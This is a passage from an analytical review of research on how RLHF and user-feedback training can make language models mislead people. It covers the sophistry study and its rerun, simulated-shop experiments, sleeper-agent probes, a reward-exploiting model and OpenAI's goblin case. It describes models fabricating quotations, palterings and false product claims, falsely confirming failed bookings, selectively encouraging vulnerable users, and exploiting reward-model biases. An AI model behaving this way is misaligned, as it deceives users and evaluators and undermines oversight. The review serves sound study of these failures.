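A policy can exploit a flaw in its reward model without fooling anybody, as the garbled Reddit summaries showed. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also produces errors that people fail to notice. They use the term *unintended sophistry* for cases where a model becomes better at convincing evaluators that wrong outputs are right, though nobody trained it to mislead. In many earlier experiments, researchers had deliberately induced the misleading behaviour. They trained the "sleeper agent" models of 2024, for example, to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

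The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Later that year, another team reran part of it and argued that the models had learned to mislead mainly because of mistakes in the training setup.

### Tasks that evaluators struggle to check

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. From the four answer options, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task uses APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

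Both starting policies had 7 billion parameters. One was a version of Llama 2 trained to imitate human answers and arguments, and the other was a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on the reference solutions. The researchers then trained both further with PPO.

For the reading task, they tried two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on people's judgments of answers and arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of AI debate, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

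For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had judged programs largely by writing simple unit tests, about 2.4 per program. So the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was fully correct (0.49). The correlation between two evaluators was 0.63. The programming run isn't strictly RLHF, because its reward is an automatic check, but it tests what happens when that check is as shallow as the ones people make.

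Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the outputs for the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience judged those for the programming task. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 and 20 people, but dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Those who stayed earned more for correct verdicts, so they were probably more careful than typical annotators. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

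Readers had three minutes to decide, with the passage on the screen. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could search it but not read all of it. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions couldn't affect it.

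| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | barely changed | about 52% → 50% | barely changed |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators on the reading task misjudged its answers more than half the time, even though they had the passage in front of them. Their error rate before the model's training was already 42.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

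The changes in approval and error also indicate what kind of mistakes became more common. Let F⁺ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and F⁻ the share that are right but rejected. Then

error rate = F⁺ + F⁻
approval − correctness = F⁺ − F⁻

If correctness stays the same, the rise in F⁺ is half the sum of the rises in error and approval. For programming, F⁺ rose by about 14 points and F⁻ hardly moved, as one would expect if training had only made bad programs more convincing. With the task-specific reading reward, F⁺ rose by about 11 points and F⁻ by about 5. Evaluators also became worse at recognising right answers, so training had made the outputs harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

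Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers under the two rewards used in the reading task, and for 90% of programmers. They also checked whether evaluators had put less effort into judging the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result has the weakest statistical support, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both reading results.

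The researchers also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, the true reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not improve the arguments. Unconvincing arguments led many evaluators to answer "not sure". A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have preferred the less accurate one.

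### How wrong answers became convincing

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the text, full of economic estimates in dollars and percentages. The evaluator agreed because of the statistics. In another case, both versions wrongly claimed that characters called the Belphins were aliens, not robots, and quoted the story in support. The evaluator saw that the starting model's quotation didn't support its claim, but accepted the trained model's evidence.

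The starting model also tended to contradict itself, for example by defending one option at length and then arguing for the other. Evaluators caught this easily. After training, the model argued consistently for one side, and its remaining fallacies were subtler. This consistency removed a cue that had helped evaluators notice when the model was wrong.

The same thing happened with programs. In a problem about selling cinema tickets to a queue, the starting model's program read the entries one and two places back in the queue without checking that they existed. The evaluator spotted the mistake at once. The trained model's program had no such obvious mistake, and it passed all five of the evaluator's tests despite being wrong. Avoiding common mistakes is an improvement, but the errors that remain are the ones that evaluators don't look for.

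Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair of programs, the starting model's version passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its clear structure let the evaluator find the bug. The trained version passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on tests, all of which the program passed.

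Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, so they also passed the easy tests that evaluators wrote.

### Why a probe found nothing

If people miss the errors, one might try to detect them with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for sleeper agents from very little data. They recorded a model's states when it answered "yes" and "no" to the question whether it was a helpful AI, and took the difference between them. They then measured how far the states behind any other output pointed in that direction. The probe scored 99.3% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers, where guessing gives 50%.

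Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to their own trained model. They replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and searched over many settings, but even the best result was not much better than guessing. They conclude that a method's success at detecting deliberately built deception is weak evidence that it will catch unintended sophistry.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the probe's failure is also evidence about what the model was doing. A sleeper agent writes bad code when it receives a trigger, so its internal states can differ with and without the trigger before it writes any code. A model that simply makes mistakes may have no internal state that separates its wrong programs from its right ones. The failed probe is at least as compatible with a model that doesn't register its errors as with one that hides them. It doesn't establish which is true, because a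 different probe might have found a difference.

### What the models had been able to read

The critique began as an attempt to build on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and reported what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR's 2026 blog track. As in the original experiment, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting checkpoint that came with the code answered B 88.5% of the time.

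The code contained a possible explanation. During training, the program cut each story off at 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage, so the policy saw only the beginning. To test how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in about 86 to 88% of cases. It answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its judgement is a reasonable guide, though nobody checked it against human readers.

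The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's answer and argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story when it was trained on human verdicts. Without the story, a reward model can't check whether a quotation is genuine or an argument fits the plot. It can only score how plausible the argument sounds, using some general knowledge of how stories tend to go.

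Together, these limits nearly guarantee the pattern in the table. A policy that can't work out the answer will be right about half the time whatever it does, so it can earn more reward mainly by arguing better. Its accuracy stays about where it started, as in the second row of the worked example about polish. The finding that correctness barely changed is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does when a model could have learned to be right.

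Wen and colleagues had cited the rise in correctness in the run with the true reward as evidence that their training code worked. That run shows that PPO could improve the policy when the reward allowed it, but not that the policy was given enough of the story. Some improvement was possible even with shortened text, because about one question in eight could still be answered from the opening and a model can pick up hints from how the right and wrong options are worded.

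Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these limits, which is slightly too strong. An appendix table about the training data lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But a reader could easily miss this, because the main text describes human evaluators who had the passage. The main text also doesn't mention the shortened stories.

### Rerunning the training with the whole story

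Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose with it.

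Because several things had changed at once, they also ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but removed the story from the reward model's input and again shortened it for the policy. The results fill three of the four cells in a two-by-two comparison.

| Model and prompts | Story shortened for the policy and hidden from the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | about 52% → 50% | not run |
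| New (Llama 3.1) | little better than chance | 49% → 72% |

The bottom row is good evidence that access to the story matters. With the same model and prompts, RLHF improved accuracy greatly when the story was available and hardly at all when it wasn't. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers in the required format. Accuracy on the training curve begins at 36%, worse than guessing between two options, and early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before answering. But the ablation used the same format and stayed near chance, so format alone can't explain a rise to 72%.

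In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their results in the left column contradict this. They define reward hacking here as a rising training reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the ablation, even though the text was still missing. Missing text may have been necessary for the effect, but it wasn't sufficient. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test which.

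The prompts are a plausible explanation for the different results. The new ones describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the tactics that had fooled evaluators in the original study. If the marks worked as described, the reward model had some protection against fabrication even when it couldn't read the story. The new setup would then test RLHF with a built-in fact check as well as with the bugs removed.

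The definition of the effect that disappeared also matters. In the original run, accuracy fell by only about two points, so the difference between a run with reward hacking and one without it could be small. Unintended sophistry requires wrong answers to become more convincing, whether or not accuracy falls. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could be making its wrong answers more convincing, and only human evaluators could show whether it was.

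The rerun covered one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. The task-specific reward model also lacked the full story, so it probably had similar problems, but nobody has retrained it with the full story. Computing power was a real constraint, since each run with full stories took eight large graphics processors about three days.

### The programming result is harder to explain away

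On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found milder versions of the same problem. The training code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions (they give figures of about 30% and 35%), so the model sometimes had to solve a problem without seeing all of it. The training code also limited each program to 384 tokens. A program that runs past the limit is cut off and fails its tests, which might push the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

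This could explain part of the loss of readability. It less easily explains why wrong programs passed evaluators' tests more often, because the reward for passing two easy tests would encourage that without any shortening. The policy also saw about two thirds of the problems in full, whereas on the reading task it could rarely have found the answer. In the forum version of their critique from December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they would be somewhat surprised if these issues accounted for most of the programming effect. They didn't retrain any programming models, so the question is open.

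The programming result is therefore the more credible account of cause and effect, even though it involved fewer evaluators. But it supports a narrower claim, that training on a shallow check can produce programs that satisfy other shallow checks, including those that people make in ten minutes. The experiment didn't use a reward model trained on programmers' preferences, so it doesn't show that one would have the same effect.

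### Whether evaluators could have checked

The original researchers reply that the missing information was part of the design. Real people with limited time can't check a long reference text against every answer they judge, so a reward model without the text imitates their situation. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford the long inputs that leading laboratories use. They did not prompt the model to deceive or reward it for deceiving. They argue that if an exploitable reward were enough to make the result intentional, all training on human preferences would count as intentional deception.

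They are right about intention. A bad reward can teach a model to mislead even if nobody wants it to, and this can happen in a careless setup as well as a careful one. But they also describe the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers give a known flaw to study the consequences. That description is hard to reconcile with the paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that used deliberately flawed rewards.

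The argument about realism gives a reason to hide the story from the reward model, but not from the policy. A lawyer has normally read a contract even if her client may have no time to read it. Similarly, developers who train a model to answer questions about documents will usually want it to see the documents, and a policy that can't see them can offer only a good argument.

The comparison with earlier human judges is also imperfect. The original paper's first author pointed out to the critics that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study hadn't read the whole story either. But those judges had other help, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations, so their verdicts could depend on information that the reward model never received. A model trained on those verdicts without that information can learn only how they depend on the way an argument sounds.

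Neither team tested the most informative case, in which the policy has read the whole story and the reward model hasn't. This resembles the situation that most worries people about RLHF, where a model knows more than its evaluators. The true answer may be easier to defend because the story contains more genuine evidence for it, in which case even a reward model that can't check the story would push the policy towards accuracy. But a policy that knows the story may instead become better at choosing misleading passages. The formal results on evaluators who see only part of what happened allow for this outcome.

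### What the human judgements still show

The critique changes the explanation for the human results but leaves the results intact. Evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they could consult the story and the reward model could not. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because a policy can earn high scores from a reward model with text that any reader would reject. Yet arguments optimised for that reward model also worked well on people who had the story and three minutes. This is good evidence about evaluators who can't properly check an answer, and about models whose reward depends little on being right.

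The original experiment isn't evidence that RLHF in general leaves accuracy unchanged while approval rises. Accuracy rose in the only run with full stories, though that run used a different model and has no human judgements to compare with the original ones. Chandna and colleagues thought that a policy would probably have to exploit its reward model before it could exploit people, and their rerun showed no sign of reward model exploitation. But a model can become more accurate and still make its remaining errors more convincing, as in the first row of the worked example. Nobody has measured whether evaluators would accept more of the 28% of answers that the retrained model still got wrong.

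Suppose those errors became as convincing as the ones in the original experiment, so that evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers instead of 46.7%. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would still fall, from about 24% to 20%. If accuracy stayed near 50%, as in the original run, that share would rise from about 22% to 35%. A reader would be better off overall with the more accurate model, but worse at recognising when it was wrong.

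Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the study with a corrected setup. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that satisfaction and several kinds of misleading language rose together after RLHF, but it used different tasks, so it can't show whether this study's reading or programming results would hold up. A direct replication would need new evaluators, some of whom would have enough time to read the whole passage. If their false positive rate stayed low while the three-minute readers' rate rose, the time limit would explain much of the effect.

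## Experiments that train for immediate user satisfaction

In a simulated shop, an assistant has the product details, a customer has to ask for them, and training rewards the assistant for how satisfied the customer is when the conversation ends. This setup comes closer to a case that neither team in the reading experiment tested, in which the model has the facts and its raters don't.

### A shop where the customer can't check the product

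*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the shop to study what happens when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Each scenario offers three options for a product, such as a television, each with a price and eight features. The assistant has a product sheet that marks each option's features as present, absent or unspecified. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the sheet. In some versions of the shop she can see the prices, and in others she has to ask for those too.

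During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the shop whose service it rated more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants. This is strictly reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so its relevance to RLHF depends on how well the simulated customer imitates people. The researchers tested this by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, but that is a small test. A simulator that matched the majority in only 90% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about a third of the time.

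Besides satisfaction, the researchers measured what the customer got out of the visit:

- U = 0 if she buys nothing
- U = −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature she needs
- U = (lowest price of a suitable product)/(price she paid) if her purchase is suitable

As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Llama 2, trained with PPO, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase counts as negative, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Direct preference optimisation gave a similar result (0.95 and −0.51). Ratings and utility also moved apart in experiments that used restaurant recommendations or course advice instead of a shop.

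In one scenario, the customer needed an 8K television. Two of the three sets had 8K resolution. The third was the cheapest, at $1,010, but the sheet didn't list its resolution. The trained assistant recommended the third as an affordable 8K set, and the customer bought it.

This failure is easy to learn in the shop because the customer's rating depends entirely on what the assistant tells her, and the assistant faces no penalty for giving good news. Many real customers can read reviews or look up a specification before they buy, so the experiment is most relevant to advice that people can't check until they have acted on it.

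### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to collect the rating later. After the customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, for example whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution, and only then does she rate the service. The two kinds of rating estimate different quantities:

immediate rating: E[U | the customer's beliefs after the conversation]
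hindsight rating: E[U | the simulator's information about the product]

The assistant can raise the first by making the customer too optimistic. If the simulator doesn't receive the conversation as input, the assistant can raise the second only by changing what she buys. The table shows the results for Llama 2 with PPO.

| When the simulated customer rated the service | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
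| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Hindsight helped even when the simulator was a small, less accurate model. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the facts. But an assistant can still learn to exploit a consistent mistake. If the simulator always showed a useless supplement curing colds, an assistant would earn good ratings by recommending it.

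Hindsight also has to reach far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that judging an outcome after N steps, when its effects continue indefinitely, misestimates the difference between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1)·(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards a step can bring. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 without hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. A customer can discover a television's resolution on the first evening, but she may need years to find out whether a course helped her career.

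Users may not notice some mistakes even after they see the outcome. One assistant trained with hindsight described a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. A customer who bought the $950 model would find that the racks adjusted, but not that she had overpaid.

In a separate test with real people, 200 participants each shopped in one of ten scenarios with a version of Llama 3 trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. The assistants' replies came from a prepared set. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

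| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between these assistants. For the one trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome had no significant correlation with utility. This is the best evidence from the shop about human approval, because people made the decisions and gave the ratings. But it doesn't show how much worse immediate feedback made the assistant, because nobody in the test used the original model.

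Training on immediate feedback did less damage outside the shop. On HaluEval, a benchmark where models judge whether a text contains made-up content, it lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 57% to 50% on question answering, from 58% to 51% on summaries, and by only one point on dialogue. These are yes-or-no judgements, so the original model was already not much better than guessing.

### Good news whether or not it is true

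*Machine Bullshit* examines the same trained assistants in more detail. Its title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He distinguished this from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of the assistant's sheet. In one the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and the third had no information about the feature. A language model then classified what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

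| According to the product sheet | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

The researchers call the claims in the last two rows deceptive. Claims in the middle row are unsupported but could be true by luck, and claims in the last row are false. The association between the sheet and the claim, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for a perfect association), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

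One can also calculate how much the customer learns from Llama 3's answers. Before training, 73% of its positive claims were about products listed as having the feature. Afterwards only 39% were, close to the 33% expected if it had made these claims without regard to the sheet, since the three versions were equally common. Its claims that a product lacked the feature stayed about as reliable, matching the sheet 75% of the time before training and 79% afterwards, but they fell from 27% of all answers to 11%.

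Unlike a reward for polish, this reward changed the content of the answers, because the simulated customer liked being told that a cheap product was suitable.

### Measuring indifference to truth

An assistant might make false claims because training has confused it about the product sheet, or because its claims no longer depend on what it has read. *Machine Bullshit* tries to separate these explanations with a Bullshit Index:

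BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

The probability the model gives a statement when asked directly is p, which the researchers treat as the model's belief. For example, an assistant might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 that four products have a feature. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the correlation between p and y.

| Claims about the four products | r | Bullshit Index |
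|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The assistant in the second row is a systematic liar. It gets a low score because its claims still depend on its beliefs, which is why the researchers also look at the sign of r. The last row shows a weakness of the index, which rises even though that assistant's claims still follow its beliefs. The assistant claims the feature for the three products most likely to have it, and has only lowered the amount of evidence it requires. If it answered "yes" for all four products, the index would be undefined, because a correlation requires some variation in the claims.

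Training on immediate satisfaction raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665, so the correlation fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. The researchers conclude that the model mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than becoming confused about it. Some of the rise could instead come from a lower threshold for claiming a feature, as in the table's last row.

The conclusion also depends on whether p measures what the model believes. The researchers asked the model whether a product had the feature, let it answer only "1" for yes or "2" for no, and calculated p from the probabilities of the first token. When the sheet doesn't specify the feature, neither answer is correct, so the model's choice may reflect a habit of picking one number over the other. Training that rewards good news could also change how the model answers this question. A better test would add an "unspecified" option,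 vary the order of the options, and check whether the model could still report the sheet's contents correctly after training. If it could, the case that the model is indifferent to the truth rather than confused about it would be much stronger.

Cramér's V compares claims with the product sheet, so it doesn't require measuring belief. But it can't show whether a model misread the sheet or disregarded it.

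The index is harder to interpret outside the shop. On a set of 2,400 scenarios called BullshitEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, close to the maximum. The researchers calculated these scores only from scenarios containing an unwelcome fact, such as an investment fund's high risk, and they counted whether the assistant disclosed that fact as its claim. An ideal assistant would disclose every such fact, so its claims wouldn't vary and its index would be undefined. These scores are therefore poor evidence of indifference.

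### Misleading without a false claim

An assistant can also mislead people with statements that are true or too vague to be false. In one of the paper's examples, the customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended one for $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the sheet didn't specify that model's filter. The researchers call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression.

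They had a language model, o3-mini, look for paltering and three other kinds of misleading text: empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "some experts believe") and unverified claims. In the shop, after training, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. These figures appear to be percentage points. On BullshitEval, the increases were only 8 to 10 points.

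People don't agree well on these labels. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each combination of reply and category. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The participants apparently saw the user's question and the reply but not the assistant's private information. That would make paltering especially hard to recognise, because they couldn't tell what the assistant had left out.

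The language model's labels matched the majority of participants in 70% to 90% of cases. However, participants agreed with one another so little that another ten people might have produced a different majority. In a second study, participants agreed with the model's labels about 90% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which the researchers acknowledge probably influenced them. The figures for unverified claims are the most credible, because the labels matched people's judgements best there and the product sheets independently show a large rise in unsupported claims.

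The harm to customers provides another check on the labels. In a regression on the shop data, paltering was associated with customer utility that was 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect. If the regression is right, empty rhetoric alone did customers little harm, but omitting an important fact often led to a bad purchase.

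### When users supply the feedback

The simulated customer compared two shops, as a paid annotator compares two answers. Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks in a chat window, which is free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training with simulated users. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B. In each round, they collected conversations, marked the best and worst with a thumbs up or down, and retrained the model on them.

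In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. The false confirmations are a clear case of reward for appearance, since users can't tell them from real ones until they try to travel.

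In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. They rated it highly when they got it, although it was bad for them, so the problem was not a wrong answer that looked right. Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward such encouragement. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while it gave the others appropriate advice.

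This would be easy for a developer to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations would have about a 13% chance of including none of those users. The trained models also often didn't score substantially worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved scores on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Filtering the training conversations with a language-model judge worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

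The simulation made the vulnerable users easy to identify. Williams and colleagues had another language model write background details implying that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real users wouldn't come with such clear descriptions, though a long chat history might reveal something similar. The researchers admit that the simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority. The 2% result supports this if a model can identify that minority from what real users write.

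### Confidence as a learned habit

Training can also change how confident a model sounds. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that RLHF tends to make models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. It traces this to reward models that give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers are.

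The paper tests two corrections. One includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training data, so that it can learn when high confidence is appropriate. The other adjusts each reward during PPO according to how it compares with a running average of earlier rewards. Both reduced calibration error while keeping performance comparable to standard PPO. The second is limited because it uses the reward model's own scores to decide whether an answer is better than usual. If the reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, the correction can't detect that confidence is unwarranted.

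However, a reward model's bias against hedging doesn't always make the policy sound more confident, as Lamparth and colleagues showed in runs without a length penalty.

### A model built to exploit its reward model

In all these experiments, a model could learn each rewarded behaviour separately, without representing anything about the system that rewarded it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model to have a more general aim. They first trained it on invented documents describing biases of reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited other biases that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

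This matters because testers usually look for particular bad habits, such as flattery or excessive length. A model that exploits whatever biases it knows reward models have could show a new habit as soon as it learned of a new bias. Removing the known habits wouldn't necessarily remove the general tendency.

The experiment shows that a language model can have such a tendency, but not how often ordinary RLHF produces one. Marks and colleagues gave the model information about the biases and trained it to exploit them, because they wanted to test auditing methods on a model with a known hidden objective. Estimating how often the tendency arises would require a sample of models from ordinary training. Researchers could give those models documents about a made-up reward-model bias, without rewarding them for acting on it, and count how many began to exploit it.

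## What released systems show

In an experiment, researchers can train a model with and without a particular reward and compare the results. Developers of released systems combine many rewards and rarely publish how any one of them affected the model. One exception is OpenAI's published investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and OpenAI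 did not find them especially alarming.

The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users of the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Part of this came from the personality's instructions, which told the model to be playful with language. But OpenAI also suspected its training. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

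This is a looser test than the audits in which researchers changed one feature of an answer. An output that mentions goblins probably contains other jokes too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. Either way, training would have made the word "goblin" more common, because it reinforces whole outputs, including the words they contain. The 76.2% counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

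OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions increased with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them, though they remained much rarer there.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next through training data. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers then end up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them learns the habit by imitation, even without the original reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

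OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired, but this confirms only that the personality was producing many of them. To test the effect of the reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model without it, and it doesn't report doing so.

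The case is good evidence that a reward can favour a surface feature by accident and that the resulting habit can spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It isn't evidence about what people reward, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether people, another model or a written rule produced the Nerdy scores. OpenAI describes a reward for one particular style. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* makes it sound like a general judgement of quality by describing it as "meant to flag good answers".

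A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer false, and anyone can search for the word. OpenAI could count goblins across all of ChatGPT's responses, but to find unwarranted confidence, it would have to know which answers were wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

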